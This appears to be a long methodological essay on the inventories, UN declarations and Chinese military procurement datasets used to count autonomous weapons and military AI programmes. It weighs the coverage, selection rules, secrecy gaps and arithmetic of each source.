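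Most of the variables were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weapon could navigate, home in on a target or rank several targets. At an earlier stage, when the inventory had 256 systems, one exception was fire control, which Roff scored from 0 to 4. This scale appears in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides by Roff and Moyes, which also shows that Roff took the leading manufacturers from SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms companies. SIPRI's researchers used an edition of the same list to choose the countries for their inventory, so both inventories were likely to miss weapons from small firms and minor producers.

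Roff combined the variables into three indices. Self-mobility covers movement, and self-direction covers finding and ranking targets. Self-determination covers more demanding abilities, such as setting goals and learning. Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. In a simple version, x is 1 if the weapon has a function and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight of that function:

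index = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, a missile that has three of the four self-mobility functions scores 0.75.

Roff included the decision to attack in the self-determination index, alongside sharing information, setting goals, changing goals and learning. With equal weights, a weapon that decides to attack by itself but does none of the other four things scores only 0.2. Kumar reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction and that few, if any, had self-determination. Because a weapon can score low on the index and still attack by itself, this finding does not show that such weapons were rare.

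The original columns could, but *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that the dataset appears to have disappeared from Arizona State University's website, where people could once download it. Anyone using Roff's result today has to rely on summaries.

Roff's list leaves out prototypes and cancelled projects, so its total is closer than SIPRI's to a count of weapons in service. It also covers many of the guided munitions that SIPRI omitted. SIPRI's total of 381 and Roff's total of 284 can't be added together, because some weapons probably appear in both lists. SIPRI's higher total also doesn't mean that it found more autonomous weapons, since over half of its systems were unarmed.

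### The catalogue of loitering munitions

The third inventory covers a single kind of weapon in more depth. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. Eight are Israeli and four are American. The rest come from Australia, China, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan, Turkey and the United Kingdom. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of the 24 munitions.

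The catalogue describes in words how each weapon flies, how it attacks and what its operator does, rather than giving it a score. This allows it to record uncertainty that a yes-or-no column would leave out. The entry for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, for example, states that it can "possibly" attack radars without direct human supervision and gives the source for that judgement. But a reader who wants a total has to sort the weapons into categories from their descriptions, and two readers may do so differently.

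Bode and Watts deliberately chose the 24 loitering munitions to include weapons from established producers, weapons from newer ones, and weapons that armed forces had used in combat. They also kept some failures, including a British munition that never entered service. This selection is good for showing how designs have changed, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all loitering munitions have a given feature. The catalogue covers ten countries, while earlier research they cite suggests that companies in up to 24 were making such weapons.

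Bode and Watts left out Iranian systems such as the Shahed 136, because information on their autonomy was poor and analysts disagree on whether they are loitering munitions. The Shahed flies to coordinates that people enter beforehand. Leaving it out could greatly affect a count of units, since Russia had reportedly ordered at least 2,400. *Small drones, big problem*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, discusses the catalogue's companion report together with Dan Gettinger's study of "one-way attack drones", and shows a Shahed next to a Harop and a Polish Warmate. A list of one-way attack drones, a broader category, could include the Shahed without settling whether it loiters.

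Bode and Watts list the Warmate among the munitions for attacking armoured vehicles, while the catalogue lists it among those for attacking people. Either label is defensible because many loitering munitions accept different warheads, but a count by type of target would depend on which document the reader used.

All 24 munitions appear to have some ability to navigate by themselves, but their makers advertise most of them as needing an operator to authorise an attack. Bode and Watts therefore do not treat the catalogue as a list of 24 autonomous weapons. They also warn that a munition may have functions its owner never uses.

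### One weapon in three lists

The Harpy cannot be traced in the second of the three inventories, though it is the natural weapon to look for because diplomats have discussed it for years.

| | SIPRI, 2017 | Roff, 2016 | Catalogue, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Harpy qualify? | Yes | No, under the selection rule | Yes |
| Entries | Two: Harpy and Harpy NG | None expected | One, with the NG and Mini Harpy as variants |
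| Users | Six for the Harpy, one for the NG | – | Five |
| Time in the air | 2 hours for the Harpy, 9 for the NG | – | 9 hours |
| Can it attack without approval? | Yes | – | Yes |

Roff's rule excludes the Harpy because Israel was not among the five exporters. China had bought the weapon, but no Chinese company made it, so the purchase would not have qualified it. The rule would thus have left out one of the few weapons that delegates kept citing, even though that repetition was part of the reason for starting the list.

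The other two lists agree on what the Harpy can do but on little else. They give different flying times, probably because they treat versions differently. Watts and Bode took their figure of nine hours from the manufacturer's website, and it matches SIPRI's figure for the newer Harpy NG. SIPRI's figure of two hours would then describe the older model. The treatment of versions also affects the number of weapon types, since SIPRI counts two where the catalogue counts one.

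The number of users is harder to reconcile. Watts and Bode name five users (Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey). SIPRI's printed appendix gives only a total of six, so a reader cannot tell which country is missing from the later list, or whether SIPRI was wrong to include it. The difference does not show that a country gave up its Harpys between 2017 and 2023. Naming the six users would have taken little space and let later researchers settle the question.

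Agreement between lists can also be misleading. Watts and Bode's sources included existing catalogues, and all of these researchers read company material. If two inventories contain the same claim about a weapon, it may have come from the same brochure.

### Lists from campaign groups

Campaign groups also publish lists of weapons, usually to illustrate a trend. Bode and Watts discuss one that Daan Kayser wrote in 2021 for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. It covers ten weapon systems, including drones, ground vehicles and naval craft, and four of the ten are loitering munitions. Like the Weapons Monitor from Stop Killer Robots, it is useful for finding weapons that a larger inventory has missed. But ten chosen examples are little help in estimating whether the world has 20 such weapons or 200.

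Some researchers who compile university lists work with campaigners. Bode and Watts call for a binding treaty and published their report with Article 36, a London group that promotes "meaningful human control" over weapons. Roff's project also worked with Article 36. These ties are a reason to check how the researchers chose their cases, but they do not show that the researchers coded them unfairly. Bode and Watts write that most loitering munitions cannot neatly be classified as autonomous weapons, a caveat that researchers trying to inflate a count would probably leave out.

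### No new edition

None of the three inventories appears to have been updated in 2025 or 2026. SIPRI's list of its publications on autonomy runs to September 2025 and includes no later edition of the 2017 study. In April 2026 the record page for *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* still showed the first version, although its compilers had invited readers to send corrections. Roff's data is no longer at its previous web address.

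Much has changed since SIPRI stopped counting. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that machine learning was used to recognise targets only in experiments, and that every system able to operate in a swarm was still in development or at the demonstration stage. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies in two munitions already in use, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. SIPRI's yearbook (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems and drone swarms among the technologies that armed forces now use routinely.

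The figures of 381, 154, 49 and 89 therefore need the past tense and a date, because they describe what one team had found by April 2017. They could still serve as a baseline for a new search that covered the same countries, used the same half-hour cut-off and treated guided munitions the same way.

### Do makers exaggerate autonomy or play it down?

All these inventories depend heavily on what manufacturers choose to publish. Bode and Watts prioritised material from manufacturers and defence ministries over press reports to reduce the risk of repeating rumours. That is sensible, but it leaves their catalogue more exposed to bias from manufacturers' interests.

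The usual objection is that brochures exaggerate autonomy, because it makes a product sound advanced and the companies want export orders. The best evidence is Boulanin and Verbruggen's finding that most military systems with reported autonomous navigation merely followed coordinates that a person had entered. They counted such systems anyway, so the 277 in the mobility row include many with modest abilities. Bode and Watts also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who observes that makers of loitering munitions talk up autonomy when they often mean flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what SIPRI found.

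More recently, some researchers have worried that manufacturers understate how autonomous their systems are. As "killer robots" became a diplomatic issue, companies gained a reason to stress human control. After reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya, the head of its manufacturer, STM, said its autonomous technology was "mostly used for navigation purposes". DefendTex, an Australian maker, has promised its systems "will never be autonomous". A 2018 British parliamentary report, quoted by Bode and Watts, contains the claim that manufacturers play up autonomy in marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations.

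This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an honest company would say much the same things. STM's statement could be both self-serving and true. To show that a maker had understated a weapon's autonomy, researchers would need other evidence to compare with its statements, such as software from a captured munition or an older brochure that claimed more autonomy. The inventories provide no clear case of this kind. There is also a counterexample, since the Harpy's manufacturer was still advertising the weapon as "fully autonomous" when Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue.

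There is better evidence that companies exaggerate autonomy, at least in navigation, than that they understate it in attacks, which is plausible but unproven. A company can do both by boasting about how well its drone flies while saying little about whether it can attack without approval. Counting every product that a brochure calls autonomous would then overstate the number of autonomous weapons, while counting only those whose makers admit they can attack without approval would understate it.

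Missing information also causes errors, independently of either motive. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted whether their figure of 42 systems that look after themselves was representative, since brochures and newspapers rarely mention such functions. Secrecy also varies between countries. Specifications for Taiwanese drones seldom become public because of tensions with China, whereas a company that sells abroad has to advertise. Israel accounts for all four of the operational munitions that SIPRI lists as able to attack on their own, and for a third of the 2023 catalogue. This partly reflects a real lead, because the United States, Germany and Britain cancelled their rival projects, but it may also reflect that Israeli companies export these weapons and publish brochures about them.

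Researchers could test some of this with little effort by saving a dated copy of every brochure they use. They could then compare copies to see whether a maker changed its description of the same weapon after diplomats or journalists began asking questions.

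## What governments declare: UNIDIR's portal and UN records

Governments also describe their own forces and plans in strategies, policy papers and reports to the United Nations. These declarations show what a government is willing to say in public, which can differ from what its forces can actually do. For example, a defence ministry can publish a strategy for autonomous drones years before it has any, or buy drones without publishing anything about them.

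A state that doesn't submit its views to the UN may still make autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General published 31 states' views on military AI in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). The United States, which makes Phalanx and Patriot, is not among the 31, and neither is Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2. El Salvador did reply, though none of the inventories lists it as a maker of such weapons.

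Declarations can also change while arsenals stay the same. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held outside the UN. Only 35 endorsed the 2026 document, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Endorsements are a poor indicator of military AI activity, since they fell by about 40 per cent while, as the article's title indicates, adoption was growing.

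### What the portal records

UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal, which profiles all 193 UN member states, is the widest collection of such declarations. UNIDIR gathers official documents and links to the originals in each profile, and governments can add material through a survey on the site. Users can compare states on criteria they choose and look for gaps.

The links are the most useful part for a researcher, who can check the exact wording instead of trusting a summary. But both sources of information cover some states better than others. Some governments publish more official documents than others, and the survey depends on someone in a ministry having time to fill it in. The portal also covers AI policy in general, so a strategy listed in a profile may not concern the armed forces.

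UNIDIR describes the portal as a "metric" for tracking states' progress in "AI engagement". This is fair if engagement means adopting policies and setting up agencies, but not if it means progress towards weapons.

Money may also affect what UNIDIR is willing to publish. Microsoft and eight governments, including Russia, France, Germany and Britain, supported the programme that runs the portal in 2024. UNIDIR (2026) reports that 44 donors contributed to the institute as a whole in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With so many donors, it is hard for any one of them to control the results, but UNIDIR relies on governments for funds and documents, so it has little incentive to publish guesses about their secret weapons.

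### An indicator that every country meets

A portal profile may not indicate military AI activity. The table uses invented numbers to compare this indicator with two narrower ones. It assumes that 20 of the 193 UN members have an autonomous weapons programme, though nobody knows the real figure.

| Indicator | States that meet it | With a programme | Without one | Share with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
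| Has a profile on the portal | 193 | 20 | 173 | 10% |
| Has published a defence AI policy | 40 | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| Has officially named a weapon that attacks without approval | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, every state has a profile on the portal, including all 20 with programmes. A randomly chosen state has a 10 per cent chance of having a programme, and finding its profile doesn't change that. An indicator helps only if states with programmes meet it more often than states without them. Here, 75 per cent of states with programmes have a defence AI policy, compared with 14 per cent of states without programmes. Finding such a policy is therefore evidence of a programme, though most states that have one are still false positives. The third indicator produces no false positives but misses 14 of the 20 programmes.

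The first indicator is useless because every state meets it, which is clear even without knowing the true number of programmes. "Uses AI in its armed forces" will become useless for the same reason as more armies buy translation software and tools for scheduling repairs.

Defence policies are a better indicator, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has mapped them for 45 countries. Its map includes a timeline and covers policies on AI ethics, safety, procurement, adoption and working with allied forces. MacKenzie reports in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* that much of the existing policy is "guidance or political signaling" rather than binding rules on what forces may buy or deploy. A count of policies would also include both those that promote autonomous weapons and those that restrict them.

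Researchers would learn more from national strategies if they recorded what each one contains as well as counting them. A strategy with a named weapon, a budget and a delivery date is much stronger evidence of a programme than one with a promise to "harness" AI. Researchers could also check a few years later whether any purchase followed, which would show how often strategies lead to programmes.

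### UNIDIR's work on uncrewed systems

UNIDIR has come closer to counting programmes at sea. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) identifies 60 programmes for uncrewed maritime systems in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024. It also reports more than 40 attacks in those years, with a marked rise from 2023.

They selected systems that were uncrewed and worked on or under the water. A boat full of explosives that a person steers by video link all the way to its target therefore belongs in the study, although it does not select the target itself. The figure of 60 could include many autonomous weapons or hardly any, and it does not cover drones in the air or on land. It is still a more informative record of how many countries are working on uncrewed naval systems than any count of strategies, because it concerns equipment.

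UNIDIR's earlier survey, *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems* (2023), introduces and compares these technologies for diplomats and other non-specialists, but deliberately omits the critical functions. It uses "autonomy" for AI that helps a vehicle navigate or identify objects, and sets aside the rule-based automation behind the use of the vehicle's weapons. The Harpy's ability to match a radar signal and dive on the source is arguably that kind of automation. A researcher who searched the survey for "autonomous" systems would therefore collect vehicles that steer themselves.

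UNIDIR has also gathered governments' opinions directly, through five regional consultations it facilitated for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands before the 2026 REAIM summit. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) describes changes in national views and policies. This is good evidence of what officials worry about, but officials at a consultation have no reason to list their countries' weapons stocks.

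### Replies under resolution 79/239

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and risks. The replies are the largest set of official statements on military AI, but the resolution asked for views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

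The UN sent its request on 12 February 2025 and printed the replies that arrived by 11 April. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* also links to late submissions, so the count of 31 is a minimum.

The Secretary-General's summary is of little use for counting because it doesn't identify who said what. For instance, it reports that "several States" described their own efforts to use AI in defence operations, but neither names nor counts them. The full replies in the annex are attributed, but they can be just as general. Argentina lists logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefence and training among its priorities for AI, and warns that autonomous systems could spread to armed groups, but it names no system of its own and gives no quantities.

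### Armed drones in the UN Register

The UN Register of Conventional Arms contains more concrete information. Governments have reported their arms imports and exports to it each year since the General Assembly set it up in 1991. It has seven main categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. States also report small arms, and may add the weapons they hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers.

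Armed drones come under two of these headings. In 2016, a United Nations expert group recommended adding them to the combat aircraft category, which now has a subdivision for fixed-wing drones. The helicopter category has one for rotary-wing drones. According to UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*, a fixed-wing drone qualifies if it attacks with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". A rotary-wing drone must also have a built-in aiming and fire-control system, which would exclude a shop-bought quadcopter that just drops a grenade.

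Neither description mentions autonomy, so a remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets would go on the same line of the form. Loitering munitions are also hard to classify because the drone is itself the weapon. A government could reasonably report the Harpy as a drone or as a missile, or decide that it fits neither description. Phalanx is far too small for the artillery category, so it enters the Register only as an unmentioned part of a warship.

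García García and colleagues point out that most uncrewed boats and submarines fall outside the Register's categories. They presented four options for closing this gap to the experts who reviewed the Register in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope in line with the 2025 recommendations, so researchers comparing reports from before and after the change need to check which descriptions applied.

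UNODA (2026) counts 75 states that reported in 2025 (39 per cent of UN members), up from 71 the year before. Many of the other 118 probably bought and sold no major weapons, so a missing report doesn't necessarily mean that a state is hiding something. A government that had no transfers can declare this to the Register in a "nil report", which is useful evidence because a missing report doesn't show whether there were any transfers.

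Coverage looks much better by volume. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently, and 175 states have reported at least once. But proliferation to new owners can involve very small deals. A country's first 20 loitering munitions hardly affect the volume of world trade and could easily be in the roughly 10 per cent that the Register misses.

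Each transfer has two governments that could report it, which helps. If every state had an independent 39 per cent chance of reporting, at least one side would report 63 per cent of transfers:

1 − (1 − 0.39)² = 0.63

Only the country itself can report the weapons it makes for its own army, and that part of the form is optional. If Arland sells 50 munitions to its neighbour, either government can disclose the sale, but only Arland can disclose that its army has ordered another 5,000 from its own factory.

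### SIPRI's arms transfers database

SIPRI keeps a separate database of international transfers of major weapons since 1950. Its researchers compile it from open sources, so a deal can appear even if neither government reported it. Entries give the supplier, the recipient, the weapon's model and a short description of its type.

The database has no column for autonomy, so a researcher has to take a list of models from elsewhere, such as the 2023 catalogue of loitering munitions, and look up who bought each one. This would be a sensible way to check the catalogue's five Harpy users against the six in SIPRI's 2017 appendix. The database cannot show which version of the software a buyer received. It also cannot show weapons a country makes for its own forces, which is a serious gap for the United States, China and Israel.

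SIPRI's totals for the volume of trade are even less suitable. They represent weapons' military value with an index based on production costs, so a few fighter jets can count for more than a large shipment of cheap munitions.

### Do states with more to hide report less?

Supporters of voluntary reporting regard it as a confidence-building measure, a step states take to make each other less suspicious. UNODA argues that openness reduces misunderstandings, can discourage military build-ups and gives early warning of trouble. Reporting also adds to the data that research institutes gather themselves, because governments know things about their weapons that don't appear in brochures. Even a partial report gives outsiders claims to check.

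States with the most to hide may report the least. If so, the data would be missing where it matters most for counting autonomous weapons, and more reports from peaceful countries would make it look more complete without filling those gaps.

The UN's records support this objection less than one might expect. The printed replies under resolution 79/239 include ten of the 12 arms-producing countries that SIPRI searched for its 2017 dataset, all but the United States and Sweden. Of the other 181 UN members, 21 replied, or 12 per cent. Large exporters also report more reliably to the Register. Small ministries may lack staff, and UNODA mentions "reporting fatigue".

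But states' willingness to report depends on what they are asked. The ten producers sent opinions, which they could do without giving anything up, and an exporter that reports a sale discloses something the buyer might report anyway. Neither shows that the producers would reveal which of their weapons can attack without approval. The objection is therefore strong when applied to what states leave out, though weak when applied to which states take part.

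Governments with no secret programme may still report little if they expect others to use their data to impose sanctions. In a United Nations transcript of a General Assembly committee debate, one delegation praised the Register but was "skeptical" about widening its scope. The delegation recalled that others had used the Register for purposes outside its remit, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes.

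UNIDIR's answer is, in effect, that states can be transparent without waiting for everyone to agree. UNIDIR (2025) calls its portals and digital tools "decentralized confidence-building measures" that help states "move beyond deadlock". The portal can use a published strategy whether or not the government fills in a survey, and states can share more without a treaty. This is a good answer for policies but a limited one for weapons, because UNIDIR cannot collect an official document that no government has released.

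Making reports compulsory would help, though perhaps less than the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting rate suggests. The treaty requires its members to report their arms imports and exports every year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) found that 68 per cent of the 113 states that owed a report on 2024 had submitted one. That is well above the Register's 39 per cent, but countries that join such a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway. Even among them, almost a third had not reported by March 2026, nearly ten months after the deadline.

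The UN is still looking for voluntary options. The Secretary-General has recommended regional transparency measures for military AI and has asked an advisory board to study confidence-building measures in 2026 and 2027 (United Nations, 2026). For anyone trying to count autonomous weapons, the most useful addition would be a box on the Register's form to show whether an armed drone can attack without an operator's approval. Governments could leave it blank, as they do with their holdings, but those that filled it in would declare what researchers now have to infer from brochures.

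## Procurement notices: CSET's study of Chinese military contracts

Armed forces have to tell suppliers what they want to buy, even if they disclose little about their weapons to the UN. The PLA posts many of its procurement notices online, and CSET has built three datasets from them. These datasets describe Chinese military AI in much more detail than China's diplomatic papers do. But each row is a document, and linking a document to a weapon takes several more steps, some of which are guesses.

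### From a request to a weapon

A military purchase often starts with a request for proposal, followed by an award notice. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) treat requests as signs of demand, because they show gaps the PLA hopes to fill, and awards as signs of supply and eventually of capability. An award is stronger evidence that something will exist, because a supplier has agreed to deliver it, but a request often gives more technical detail about what the product should do.

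Neither shows that the product worked or that troops received it. Suppose Arland's army wants software that lets its loitering munitions recognise enemy radars. It announces that it intends to buy, requests bids, repeats the request when only one company bids, and names a winner. A year later it cancels the contract because the software keeps mistaking phone masts for radars. The project has produced five notices but no weapon. Among the records from 2020 that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected, 2,845 notices changed or annulled an earlier one.

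Most purchases are also for items much smaller than a weapon. The public contracts from 2020 cover items ranging from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete CH-4 combat drones. Even a contract for a CH-4 is evidence only of an armed drone, unless other evidence shows that the drone can attack without an operator's approval.

### Three datasets that do not form a series

| | 2021 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
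|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | April–November 2020 | 2023 and 2024 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Documents | 343 contract awards | 2,857 award notices | More than 9,000 requests |
| Selection | 14 keywords, then removal by hand | Hundreds of keywords and a language model | Same method as in 2025 |

CSET found 343 awards in eight months of 2020 and 1,249 in the last eight months of 2024, more than three and a half times as many. Some of the rise is probably real, but the later search used far more keywords. The buyers also differ: the PLA's service branches awarded only 188 of the 343 earlier contracts, and state-owned arms companies and military institutes awarded many of the others, while the PLA itself was the buyer in most of the later notices.

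Other researchers have found different totals in PLA records. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) reports 1,617 notices that contain the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence", out of more than 850,000 records since 2020. That is about 0.2 per cent, whereas CSET put AI at 1.9 per cent of public contracts. The two percentages can both be right, because Datenna used two keywords and divided by every kind of record, while CSET used 14 and divided by public equipment contracts.

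### The 343 contracts of 2020

The first dataset came from 66,207 procurement records, of which 18,354 were public equipment contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the names of those contracts for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 by hand, about a third, as false positives even under a broad definition of AI. For example, "learning" had matched contracts for military education, and "robot" had matched ordinary factory machinery. Removing false positives did not recover any AI contracts the search had missed, such as a contract for target recognition software whose name contained none of the 14 terms.

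The researchers sorted the 343 contracts into seven applications. The largest group, with 121 contracts, was "intelligent and autonomous vehicles", and another 63 concerned intelligence and surveillance. Fedasiuk and colleagues found it difficult to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, partly because Chinese engineers often use the terms interchangeably, so the 121 contracts may include some for vehicles that are not autonomous. They also could not establish what made most of the vehicles "intelligent". At least four of the public contracts concerned satellites that adjust their own orbits or approach other objects in space.

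CSET also published an estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The calculation starts with the official defence budget of $209 billion, takes the 41 per cent that went on equipment, and then takes AI's share of the contracts:

$209 billion × 0.41 × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

The last step treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. If AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract, the resulting estimate of $1.6 billion is too high. The AI contracts CSET could see were small, with an average value of $240,000. At that average, 343 contracts would be worth about $82 million, or roughly $123 million over a full year, which is about a thirteenth of the estimate. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor because it leaves out much research and the most expensive projects are probably secret. The true figure may be higher, but the calculation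 does not establish a minimum.

### How CSET selected the 2,857 awards

For the 2025 report, McFaul and colleagues replaced most of the manual sorting with a pipeline:

1. They searched PLA award notices for a list of Chinese keywords, including "swarm", "unmanned" and "target recognition".
2. They compared the project titles of the matching notices with two further lists. Words on one list counted as signs that a notice was AI-related, and words on the other as signs that it was not.
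3. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, judged each notice against a written definition.
4. Where the title test and the model agreed, the researchers accepted the result. Where they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.
5. The model extracted the contract's value, the winner and the other bidders, and people checked a subset of its answers.
6. The researchers credited contracts won by subsidiaries to their parent organisations.

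The definition is very wide. Apart from medical systems, it covers "any award notice that may involve the development or deployment of AI-enabled systems". It also includes "hardware that may incorporate or enable" such systems, and "data collection, processing, or labeling". Because of the word "may", a notice can qualify without mentioning AI.

The keywords for titles are just as broad. They include "server", "data", "software", "analysis", "experiment" and "Beidou", the name of China's satellite navigation system. A hypothetical notice titled "data server for the personnel office" would match them. It would probably pass the language model's check too, because CSET's definition covers data processing, and then no person would review it. The notice would belong in the dataset under that definition, but it would be a false positive if counted as evidence of an autonomous weapon.

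The list of words that count against a notice is also imprecise. It includes "equipment", "communication" and "room" as well as more obvious entries such as "hospital". A title like "drone communication software" would match both lists, and McFaul and colleagues do not explain which list takes precedence. They did exclude drone batteries and spare parts, a sensible way to avoid counting one drone several times.

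The omissions matter more for autonomous weapons. The first list has no entry for "missile" or "loitering munition". Its only "loitering" term is "loitering detection", which usually refers to software that detects people hanging around. A notice for a loitering munition could still match a word such as "autonomous", but one that identified the weapon only by a code name would never reach the language model. PLA buyers often avoid naming equipment. One title in the dataset refers to a ground control simulator for "a Certain Type of UAV" (uncrewed aircraft).

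### A language model as a coder

McFaul and colleagues describe coding with language models as "fast, replicable, and accurate". It is certainly fast, and applying one prompt to every notice avoids the lapses in attention that human coders have over thousands of notices. The evidence for accuracy is weaker, because the researchers report checking a subset by hand but give neither its size nor an error rate. Having a person review disagreements between the title test and the model is a good safeguard, but it cannot catch mistakes that both make. They are likely to share some because both start from the same broad idea of AI.

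In an earlier test, in 2021, CSET used an AI research assistant, Elicit, to check how its researchers had sorted the 343 contracts by application. A newsletter quoted on the page for CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021) reports that Elicit disagreed with them half of the time on the first run. That figure can't be used as an error rate for GPT-4.1-mini in 2025, because Elicit was an older system choosing among seven categories, and some of the disagreements may have been the researchers' mistakes. It is still a reason for caution, because it shows that project titles this short leave a lot of room for interpretation.

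A better check would be to have two people independently code a few hundred notices, including some that both the title test and the model had rejected, and to publish how often everyone agreed. Researchers could also use newer models to recode the whole collection cheaply, but only if they have copies of the notices.

### Subsidiaries and parents

Crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies reduces the number of suppliers from 1,747 to 1,560, and the number with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. For example, two drone makers that won four and six contracts are both subsidiaries of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, so CSET counts them as part of one supplier.

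This is sensible for identifying who dominates the market, but it would be a poor way to count programmes, because the two subsidiaries may be working on unrelated drones. The method also relies on what companies report about themselves. The researchers looked for the parents of single-contract winners only if the winner's name began with the same four characters as one of the 338. The list could therefore omit a parent whose two subsidiaries each won one contract.

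### What the awards add up to

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a value, totaling $535.5 million over two years. McFaul and colleagues compare this with Chinese military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. They then examined the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
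| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The first two figures in the top row are calculated from the others. The bottom row contains the report's most quoted finding, that close to three-quarters (72 per cent) of these suppliers report no state ownership. But these companies won only 26 per cent of the stated value, while state-owned companies won 63 per cent, so the two measures give opposite impressions of who supplies the PLA's AI.

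The label "no reported state ownership" also does not mean that a company is private. McFaul and colleagues expect that many companies in the group have indirect or hidden ties to the state, and they chose the label to avoid guessing about ownership. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts in the group, with 20. It was a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives.

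A dataset of open notices will also overrepresent small technology firms relative to Chinese military procurement as a whole, however accurately the notices are coded. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry. Contracts for major weapons have usually gone to state-owned companies without competition.

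### Checking the growth figure

McFaul and colleagues report that AI-related notices rose by 16 per cent between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024. Their own counts are 1,039 and 1,249, which give a larger increase:

(1,249 − 1,039) ÷ 1,039 = 20%

Dividing by the later count instead gives 16.8 per cent, which may be how the published figure was calculated. The report's figure for the increase in the value of the contracts, 12.5 per cent, is correct. The report also describes May to December as seven months, although it is eight, and gives research institutions 423 contracts in one place, although the subgroups add up to 430. None of this affects the report's argument, but anyone quoting the growth rate should use 20 per cent.

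Growth in value is a less reliable measure, even when calculated correctly. The researchers compared only May to December of each year because a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing. Subtracting those periods from the totals leaves 569 notices from the early months of both years, worth $189.5 million. That is more than the value of all 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, so a few large contracts can evidently change the total substantially. Comparing the two full years despite the gap would also overstate the growth.

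### What secrecy removes

The 2020 records give a rare indication of how much is hidden, because the PLA listed many classified notices without revealing their contents. Almost a quarter of the 66,207 records were confidential or secret, but the share varied greatly by type.

| Type of notice in 2020 | Number | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 5,620 | 52% |
| Bid solicitation | 10,691 | 30% |
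| Contract award | 21,086 | 12% |
| Inquiry | 12,931 | 5% |

Requirements, which set out a technological need, were more than four times as likely as awards to be classified. Open data is therefore weakest for the documents that would be most useful for identifying an autonomous weapon. The table also understates secrecy, because it leaves out purchases that the PLA never listed. Fedasiuk and colleagues think these probably include the Chinese equivalents of major American weapons programmes.

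Public notices also omit information. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the PLA replaced parts of some texts with a row of Xs. Of the 343 notices, 331 named the supplier, but only 232 named the unit or company that would use the product and only 205 gave a price. In the later dataset, 36 per cent of contracts won by research institutions had no listed value, compared with 21 per cent of those won by state-owned companies.

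The deletion of notices from the web is a newer problem. In 2021, CSET published all 343 of the 2020 notices after removing contact details and anything that revealed where it had found them. It has not published the 9,000 requests that have since disappeared from the web, although Probasco and colleagues invite readers to contact them about sources. Withholding the documents is a reasonable precaution if publication would make the PLA hide more, but a table of coded requests, without titles or links, would reveal less than the 2021 release and still let others check the totals.

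### More than 9,000 requests without a breakdown

The 2026 dataset includes several types of document, such as early disclosures that a unit intends to buy something, requests for price quotations and open tenders. A single project can produce more than one of these, as Arland's did, so the 9,000 requests probably represent fewer than 9,000 projects.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests gives about a third, but this is not the share of Chinese military AI projects that find a supplier. Probasco and colleagues did not match requests to awards, some awards from early 2023 are missing, and others may never have become public. Projects requested in late 2024 could also have found a supplier in 2025, after the search ended.

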